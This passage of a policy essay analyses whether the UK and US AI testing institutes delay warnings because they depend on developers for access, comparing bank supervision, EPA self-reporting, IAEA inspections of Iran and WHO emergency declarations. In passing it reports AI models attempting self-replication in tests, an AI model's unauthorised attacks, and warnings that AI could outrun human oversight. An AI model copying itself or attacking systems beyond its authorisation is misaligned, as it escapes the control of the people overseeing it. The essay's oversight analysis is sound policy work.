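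California is already suing OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, so developers have good reason to worry about what else a court might see. Anthropic withheld legally privileged material from METR in October. A version of section 1828(x) that named CAISI would remove one legitimate reason for withholding records, without requiring the government to promise to ignore what it found in them.

### Two examiners at the same bank

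A legal right to see everything doesn't guarantee that inspectors will report frankly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measured how much a bank's rating depends on who examines it.

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed cycle. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The order of examiners has nothing to do with a bank's health, so if one kind consistently gives the same bank worse ratings, the difference must come mostly from the examiners. Simply comparing banks under strict supervisors with banks under lenient ones would not show this, because banks have some choice of supervisor and weak banks may choose lenient ones.

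Agarwal and colleagues found that in bank examinations from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners gave worse ratings than state examiners on all six things they assessed. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Changing from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's overall rating by about a third of the standard deviation in a single bank's ratings. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, which state examiners partly reversed by making 55% of the upgrades.

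Banks that state examiners rated more leniently than federal examiners did were more likely to run into trouble later. When the gap between the two ratings was one standard deviation wider, a bank was about 40% more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5, which regulators treat as severe distress. The result held when the researchers accounted for how much the examiners disagreed in either direction, which they did because complicated banks might be both harder to rate and more likely to fail.

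They acknowledged that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble. The 2013 draft said that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but the abstract of the 2014 published version says only that it "may" do so.

When the rotation began, banks that had faced state and federal examiners together started seeing the federal ones only at every other examination. Their ratings improved compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed, and they reported a smaller share of bad loans. The researchers took this as a sign that supervision had become more lenient.

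State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy. Local unemployment explained more of the gap than anything else the researchers tested. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

CAISI could have both of these weaknesses even if Congress gave it a right of access to every model and document. It has a small budget, and it answers to a government that wants American AI companies to succeed.

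### Banks that changed supervisor

A bank must have a supervisor, but it can sometimes switch to a different one by changing its legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide became a savings institution, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say that one of its previous supervisors had been scrutinising its property appraisals and another had criticised a type of mortgage it offered.

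The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation largely blamed delays in corrective action, which it attributed to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. Congress later abolished the OTS.

It is less clear how common such moves are. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Rosen and by Rezende suggesting that banks look for softer regulators. In their own sample, few banks switched, and the switches were unrelated to which examiner's turn it was. But banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were compared with federal ones. A developer choosing between AISI and CAISI has more freedom than these banks because it can also decline to work with either of them.

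### What polluters report about themselves

Companies know far more than regulators about their own pollution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities. No inspector could check that many, just as AISI could not reconstruct a developer's usage logs.

Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered to reduce fines for companies that report their own violations. Its fines have one part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules, such as the price of equipment it didn't install, and another that punishes the company. A company can avoid the punitive part if it discovers a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. If it discovers the violation some other way but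 meets the remaining conditions, the EPA takes 75% off the punitive part. The offer excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm.

Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that a facility was more likely to report its own violations if regulators had recently inspected it, prosecuted it or singled it out for closer attention. Here the threat of punishment brought regulators more information, while the pessimists expect it to bring them less from AI developers.

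However, *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the disclosure programme. It compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations under the programme with 551 whose violations had come to light in other ways. This comparison might hide a real effect, because regulators probably caught many of the second group by inspecting them, so that group would look heavily inspected too.

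Even if inspections encourage confessions, companies don't necessarily confess their most serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA had found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of those the EPA found. Before any reduction, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 for violations the EPA handled itself and more than $500,000 for those that went to court.

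In one set of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 involved the telephone company GTE, which had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The exclusion of serious harm must explain some of this pattern, but Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest several other reasons:

- Companies may volunteer small violations to distract regulators from big ones.
- Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak.
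- A company that admits to illegal emissions may invite a private lawsuit, which is less likely after it admits to a late form.
- The discount is worth most for violations that brought the company little gain.

The last reason can be expressed with two quantities, the punitive share of a fine (g) and the chance that the EPA would find the violation anyway (d). A company that reports pays 1 − g of the fine, while one that stays silent expects to pay d times the full fine. Reporting therefore costs less if d is greater than 1 − g.

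GTE gained $52,264 from its missing paperwork, while the punitive part of its fine would have been $2.38 million. Reporting made sense if GTE thought the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding out. If half the fine had been for money saved on pollution equipment, GTE would have reported only if it thought the chance was above 50%.

The same calculation suggests that protected reporting would work poorly for research automation. In the earlier example, the developer stood to lose 2,000 from a restriction, of which 100 was fines. If the government waived only the fines, g would be 0.05, and the developer would volunteer an alarming result only if it thought the government had more than a 95% chance of learning about it anyway. For a model that never leaves the company, that chance may be closer to 10%.

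Small disclosures still have some value. Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported themselves, and that those companies then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. If the disclosures had mainly been a distraction, performance would probably have stayed the same or got worse.

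That relief was safe partly because regulators could return. *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on another study by Short and Toffel, concludes that companies keep promises to police themselves more because regulators are watching than because regulators threaten them. An AI institute that rewarded a developer's candour with less testing would need a way to check that the developer remained candid.

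### Iran's voluntary inspections and the delay before 2005

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It can't punish a country, but its 35-member Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency is legally binding and covers Iran's nuclear material and the sites that use it. In December 2003 Iran signed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places a country has not declared. Iran never ratified the protocol but began applying it voluntarily.

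By then the agency had strong evidence against Iran. On 10 November 2003 its director general reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material, what it had done with the material and where. The board passed six other resolutions on Iran before it formally found the country in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, more than 22 months after the report. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) still based that finding on the breaches in the 2003 report.

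The resolution doesn't explain the delay directly, but it contains some clues. The director general had reported "good progress" in correcting the breaches, and Iran had promised in November 2004 to suspend uranium enrichment and related work. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran over its programme, as Langenbach recounts in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In August 2005 the board asked Iran to restore the full suspension. Iran did not, and the board made its finding the following month. Governments already had the facts to justify a formal declaration, but apparently held it back while they hoped talks would succeed.

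The board remained cautious in September. It voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not say when it would report Iran to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said Iran was getting another chance.

The resolution that condemned Iran also asked for its voluntary cooperation. It urged Iran to keep applying the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors interview people, read procurement documents and visit certain military workshops, access that even the protocol didn't require. The agency reported that it had limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work, the most important question, so it needed Iran's help.

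In February 2006 the board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol within days. Inspectors kept the access required by the binding agreement. This case fits the pessimists' argument better than any other in this comparison, because Iran withdrew voluntary access once a finding had consequences.

### The finding and the air strikes of June 2025

The board made another finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025. It followed an investigation, begun in 2018, into uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared (The Iran Primer, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, 2024). Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Murphy, 2026). Within three weeks Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

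Most of the immediate loss of access seems to have come from the bombing. The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it says is the text of the agency's November 2026 report, which gives the sequence:

- The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began on 13 June.
- At the end of the month it decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.
- Iran's president signed the suspension law on 2 July.

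So inspections had already stopped almost three weeks before Iran suspended cooperation. The law also tied a return to full cooperation to protection for Iran's nuclear sites, according to the Iranian outlet IMNA (*IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*). Iran's ambassador to the agency also blamed the attacks (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). He had an obvious interest in doing so, but later events partly support him. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on new inspection procedures, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the IAEA (2025) reported. If Iran had simply been punishing the agency for its finding, it would have had little reason to treat bombed and undamaged sites differently.

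The board's later actions may have done further damage. Iran warned in November 2025 that another critical resolution would harm cooperation. The board passed one on 20 November, and Iran wrote to the agency the same day to end the Cairo agreement. But Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* points out that Iran had already called the agreement void, and an agency report had said that Iran had done nothing to implement it. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* adds that Iran had responded to earlier rebukes by reducing cooperation or expanding its nuclear work. Nobody can know how Iran would have responded to the June finding if the bombing had not started a day later.

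In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A second war began on 28 February, with more strikes on nuclear facilities.

The board was slow to use its power. Its rules required it to report the June 2025 finding to the Security Council, but it put this off in June, September and November 2025 to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3. The referral could lead to sanctions, but Russia and China voted against it and can veto any penalty in the Security Council, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) noted.

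Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, though it hasn't claimed that Iran did so. Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, and the agency no longer knows what has happened to it. The agency has suggested that Iran let inspectors return in small steps.

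### Who can afford to refuse

Iran's legal duty to accept inspections applied throughout, and the director general insisted in 2025 that no circumstances could suspend it, but inspectors still could not get in. Bank examiners' legal right of access works because a bank that refuses them can lose its business. Iran risks further sanctions by refusing, but Russia and China can block new ones at the UN. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets a country withdraw on three months' notice. Cooperation had not given Iran much protection either, since the bombing began while inspectors were still in the country.

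Punishment had opposite effects on polluters and on Iran because Iran could limit inspections more easily. A factory can't easily move, and the EPA can inspect it whether or not the owner reports a violation, so the owner may gain by reporting one before an inspector finds it. In 2006 Iran could withdraw the access it had given inspectors voluntarily, and after it did, they had less chance of finding what it had not declared. A threat to punish is more likely to produce information if the inspector has another way to get it.

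The US government could act more like a bank supervisor toward American developers if Congress made access to their models and records a condition of something they can't do without, such as permission to run their largest data centres. A developer would then lose more by refusing access than by revealing most findings, including findings about its automated research. It could still try to do that research abroad, and an examiner worried about the American AI industry might still be lenient.

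Britain has much less to withhold, because an American developer could give up its British customers and keep the rest of its business. Without a testing law, AISI's access to American models is closer to the inspections that Iran allowed under the Additional Protocol and could end within days.

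## Whether dependence on access makes official declarations late

AISI's directors know that they could lose access to American models within days. When their staff find something alarming, the directors have to consider how a public warning would affect their access for the next test. A declaration is an institute's official statement that AI has reached a capability threshold or is close to it, and the declaration lag is the time between AI crossing the threshold and that statement. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, dependence on access could lengthen this lag by leading officials to wait for a little more evidence than they would if developers had to allow testing.

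### Waiting, testing and caution

An institute can't begin until it has the model or the records it needs. The wait can be long for research automation because the companies hold most of the evidence.

Testing then takes time, even when the developer is helpful. The best measured example is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published its report on 5 November, 85 days after it started. There was also some waiting before the study started. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had begun the process with METR "earlier in the year", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid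 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The rest of the lag comes from extra caution. An institute may wait for more evidence even when it already has enough to convince a tester with no access to lose.

### How sure an institute has to be

Suppose an institute is deciding whether to declare that AI has crossed a threshold. Let t be the probability, in its own judgement, that AI has done so. The decision also depends on:

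- M, the harm that a correct declaration averts
- F, the cost of a false one, such as needless restrictions and lost credibility
- L, the value of the access that the institute loses by declaring

The institute loses L whether its warning is right or wrong. If staying silent counts as zero, its expected gain from declaring is

t × M − (1 − t) × F − L.

This is above zero when

t > (F + L) / (M + F).

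The numbers here, like those in the access decision, are only illustrative. If M is 10, F is 2 and access isn't at stake, so that L is zero, the institute should declare once t passes 2/12, or 0.17. A warning at that point would probably be wrong, but it is justified because missing a real danger is so much worse than a false alarm. If L is 3, the threshold rises to 5/12, or 0.42.

Converting the two bars to odds shows how long the higher one delays a declaration. The lower bar, a probability of 2/12, means odds of 1 to 5, and the higher bar, 5/12, means odds of 5 to 7. The natural logarithms of these odds are about −1.61 and −0.34, a difference of 1.27. Suppose AI really has crossed the threshold, and each month's evidence adds 0.5 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 1.65. The institute then needs 1.27 / 0.5 months, or about two and a half, to get from the lower bar to the higher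 one.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows. M is 10 throughout.

| Case | Bar if L were zero | Bar with L | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 2, L = 3 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 2.5 months |
| Access is worth more (L = 6) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4.6 months |
| False alarms are very costly (F = 20, L = 3) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 1 month |
| Evidence arrives four times as fast (F = 2, L = 3) | 0.17 | 0.42 | 19 days |

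Dependence matters less when false alarms are very harmful, because the institute would want strong evidence anyway. If L reached 10, the bar would be 1, so the institute would gain nothing by speaking even if it were certain.

An institute could reason this way with the best of motives. L stands mainly for the later dangers it would miss after losing access, so a conscientious director has to count it. However, the formula compares only declaring now with never declaring, while a real institute can also wait a month and look again. Waiting lowers the risk of a false alarm but also reduces M, because ministers have less time to act.

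### Ebola in 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced this problem for much longer than AISI. Governments are legally required to report dangerous outbreaks to it, but it can't enter a country that refuses it access. It relies on health ministries for case counts, samples and permission to work.

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. It declared an international emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails and documents showing that WHO staff had raised the possibility of a declaration in early June, two months before it came. In a June memo, WHO's directors told their chief, Margaret Chan, that even calling a committee to discuss an emergency "could be seen as a hostile act". One director regarded a declaration as a last resort.

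By June WHO had its own people in the affected countries, and laboratories had identified the virus months before, so caution seems to explain most of those last two months of delay. It is harder to say how much of the caution came from dependence on access. The documents show that officials worried about angering African governments, damaging the countries' economies and interfering with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Only the first of these worries is about access. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for epidemic diseases, told the Associated Press that the agency had made wrong decisions, but she defended the delay by citing the economic harm an alert could do.

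That harm did occur. An independent panel appointed by WHO found in its *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015) that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, but it still called the delay unjustifiable. WHO may also have overestimated L. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone didn't expel WHO after the declaration, and they badly needed the foreign help that followed.

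WHO had another reason to hesitate: critics had accused it of exaggerating the danger of swine flu after it declared an emergency in 2009, so officials had recently learned how much a false alarm could hurt them. That raises F in the formula, and it would have given an agency with a guaranteed right of entry the same reason to hesitate.

### WHO and China in January 2020

WHO spent much of the first weeks of COVID-19 waiting for information. Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, but more than a week passed before anyone published it. The Associated Press reported in June 2020, from recordings of internal meetings, that WHO officials were praising China in public while complaining in private that it was giving them too little data. They hoped the praise would persuade China to share more.

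WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided, so WHO did not declare an emergency. Its director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January. Two days later the committee met again and Tedros declared the emergency, adding that this was "not a vote of no confidence in China". Between the committee's two meetings, confirmed cases rose from about 600 to nearly 8,000.

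In *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. If so, caution delayed the declaration by at most eight days. WHO could have saved more time if China had supplied its data promptly than if the committee had been braver. But the effects of caution and missing data are hard to separate, because the committee might have been less divided if China had told it more.

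China did not shut WHO out afterwards, and a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts toured the country in February. This suggests that the feared loss of access didn't happen, but Tedros had taken care not to offend, and China might have reacted differently to a blunter declaration. The atomic agency's board was similarly patient with Iran, for much longer.

### Why Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were late

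The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 suggests that supervisors with a full legal right to see everything are not much quicker to give warnings, which would mean that dependence on access is not the main cause of late ones. The Federal Reserve could read the bank's books whenever it wanted, and the bank could not have refused without ruining itself.

On 28 April 2023, the Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. In November 2021, supervisors had found basic weaknesses in how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, but they kept rating it satisfactory in that area. They lowered its management rating in August 2022 and started preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action. The bank collapsed seven months later, before they had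 finished the memorandum. It then had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

Barr's team found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they saw a problem, they kept collecting evidence after they already had enough to act. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure in previous years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion.

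So the bar was high even though L was close to zero. A change in political mood and a habit of seeking consensus had helped raise it. A supervisor who condemns a sound bank also does real damage, particularly if the news gets out. This was only one bank, and its supervisors were slow to act on private findings, not to make a public declaration. But officials who lose nothing by speaking can be just as late, so a delay of several months by an AI institute wouldn't by itself be evidence of dependence.

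### Six days for Mythos Preview

AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview within six days of the model's announcement in April 2026. This is very quick for an official body, and it shows that voluntary access doesn't always make an institute slow.

It was also an easy case. AISI had the model before the announcement, so most of the waiting and testing took place before the day count began. AISI was also very unlikely to lose access for agreeing with what Anthropic had already said about the model's hacking abilities, so L was near zero and AISI had no reason for extra caution.

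The fast answer was also a little out of date. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, points out that a later AISI report showed a substantial gap between the early version of the model it had first examined and the final one. Ministers who relied on the April result would have underestimated the model. This too is a kind of lag, and readers can notice it only from a dated statement of which version the institute tested.

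AISI had been frank about other dangers well before that. In December 2025 it reported that models' success rate on its tests of self-replication, in which an AI tries to copy itself to other computers, had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It added that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI could run those tests on its own premises with models it already had.

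### What AISI told the prime minister

AISI has most reason to fear losing cooperation over research automation. Its most prominent statement on the subject is the letter to Andy Burnham dated 29 November. De Zoete and Burnikell took four pages to make their case.

Their main claim was that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought recursive self-improvement "a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that today's safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

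The directors thought AI could speed up technical progress considerably as early as 2027, according to Inc. Russia. They thought the danger could arise without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, adds that the directors knew of no way to fully ensure that a model always acts as its developer intends.

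They acknowledged that they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. They said it might not speed up because computing power and new training data were in short supply and current AI could not interpret ambiguous results by itself. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

Some of the evidence came from AISI's own three years of research into what models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. For example, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less. The striking numbers on research automation came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest of the evidence came from independent research organisations.

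AISI needed no special access to learn some of the commercial evidence it gave Burnham, because the companies had published it on their websites. Anthropic had published its estimate of Claude's share of the research on 17 September, and OpenAI had published its own measures on 6 September. But the letter also gave OpenAI's spending on agents for September, a month that had barely started on the 6th, so AISI presumably received that figure later.

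This is a declaration only in a loose sense. AISI named no threshold, and said that something was approaching, not that it had arrived. Saying that capabilities "could" outrun control is compatible with almost any probability, so readers can't tell from the wording how likely this had to be before AISI would say it.

### The 84 days and the 73 days

OpenAI published 84 days before the date of AISI's letter and Anthropic 73 days before it. The table adds two dates from METR's work.

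| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold | 137 |
| 6 September | OpenAI publishes its measures of research automation | 84 |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its measures | 73 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic | 24 |
| 29 November | Date of AISI's letter | 0 |

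The July date comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold at which the company was supposed to treat automated research as a warning sign. If that is right, the true lag is nearer to 137 days than to 84. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known this in July, and METR reached its view only after weeks inside the company.

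Ordinary caution could explain all 84 days. METR needed 85 days to assess a single company thoroughly, with better access than AISI is known to have had. According to Infobae, METR's views on what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during the assessment, so an earlier report could have reached a different conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty. Even Anthropic, which has all the data, had not yet said publicly where it stood against its own policy. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report on this within weeks.

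One weakness of this defence is that AISI's letter was not a study like METR's, and its main facts didn't need 85 days of work. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had already put the speed-up at 1.7 times, according to Infobae. METR measured a higher figure, 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Private access therefore changed the estimate only slightly. An institute without inside information could have warned of a marked acceleration, though with less confidence about its causes.

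Burnham's schedule explains the letter's exact date better than anything AISI learned. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the letter is dated Sunday, and he appeared before the committee of MPs on Monday. 10 Downing Street says he had been talking to AISI in the days before and asked it to publish the letter, which "briefed him on the growing risks". A suspected AI-assisted attack had also knocked out services at the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. It looks very much as though the prime minister wanted his experts' views on paper before he spoke about AI. If so, the letter's date is little evidence of when AISI formed those views. AISI may have told ministers the same thing in October. The New York Times reported that it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

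Dependence on access could have delayed a warning either because AISI feared losing access or because the companies controlled the records, and the timing helps to distinguish the two. Before 6 September, AISI would have had to reveal something the companies had not, probably from data they had lent it, so L would have been high. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own numbers, AISI risked much less by repeating them, particularly after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Fear of losing access is therefore a poor explanation for AISI's silence between 17 September and 29 November. If dependence delayed a warning, it more likely did so in the spring and summer, when Claude's share of Anthropic's research was rising fast and the public didn't know. It is not clear that AISI knew either. If it did not, the companies' control of the records would have delayed a warning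 more than officials' fear did.

AISI faced some risk during the 73 days. For the first few weeks it was trying to recover its access to American models, and the British government was being careful. On 9 September the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. WHO made similar statements about China in January 2020, though this one may have been true. AISI also published its results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks that month, which suggests it was not frightened.

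Government testers can stay silent for reasons other than dependence on developers for access, as CAISI's case shows. Its testers have kept evaluating frontier models since the administration stopped them publishing in June, according to two sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI doesn't appear to have made any public statement on research automation like AISI's. Developers had not cut off its access, and a law giving it access to every model in the country would not have allowed it to publish.

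Secrecy agreements can also remove evidence from a warning without delaying it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other developers a roadmap. If AISI has similar material, it may face similar limits. MPs reading a cautious four-page declaration would then have no way of knowing whether it rested on much more evidence than it contained.

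### Reasons to warn early

An institute might also gain by speaking, though everything so far assumes that it loses. A frightening letter gets the prime minister's attention, which brings money, staff and influence. Burnham is now offering AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. It also has a share in another £500 million that the Budget put towards testing frontier AI and defending public services against attack.

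Let A be what the institute gains from the attention. It gains A whether or not the warning is correct, just as it loses L either way, so the bar becomes (F + L − A) / (M + F). In the first example, where L is 3, an A of 3 would cancel the effect of dependence and return the bar to 0.17. An A of 4 would lower it to 1/12, or 0.08, and the institute would speak about a month and a half sooner than one with no stake in access or attention, but it would also raise more false alarms.

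The record in 2026 doesn't fit this bias very well. An institute that wanted attention could have published its own alarming reading of the companies' figures in September, when newspapers were already covering the subject heavily. AISI spoke after OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and it hedged its main claim. METR's report was the one that persuaded many observers to expect faster progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On the other hand, a letter that a prime minister reads aloud to MPs gets far more notice than a blog post, and somebody in AISI may have appreciated that. The two pressures could also roughly cancel out, in which case the date would look normal.

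### Records that would separate the causes

The Associated Press could say something about WHO's motives only because it had the emails. For AISI, a few documents with dates on them would settle most of the argument:

- The message in which Burnham's office asked for the letter. If AISI had no draft before it arrived, the date was his.
- AISI's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for data on research automation, with the dates on which the companies answered. These would measure the wait for access directly.
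- Earlier advice to ministers. A private warning in September would mean that AISI's judgement was prompt and only its publication was late.
- Successive drafts, with any comments from developers. Changes that remove evidence at a company's request are different from changes that correct a mistake.
- Any message giving future access as a reason to wait or to soften the wording. Its absence would prove little, since people rarely write such things down.

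AISI could also keep a better record by having a few of its staff write down each month the probability they give to a defined research automation milestone. It could seal these estimates until it makes a declaration. Readers could then see how high the estimates were when AISI decided to speak. If they had been at 0.4 since the summer, and AISI had warned about other dangers at 0.2, it would need to explain why it had waited.

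Open-weight models offer a further check. Anyone can download them and no developer can take them away, so L is almost zero. AISI could compare how long it takes to publish bad news about an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and about a closed model of similar ability, counting from the day it had each one. A consistent gap would be hard to explain by ordinary caution, though some of it might reflect the time a closed model's developer needs to repair flaws before anyone describes them. The comparison would work for hacking or biology, but it would provide little evidence about research automation, because downloading a model doesn't show how a company uses it.
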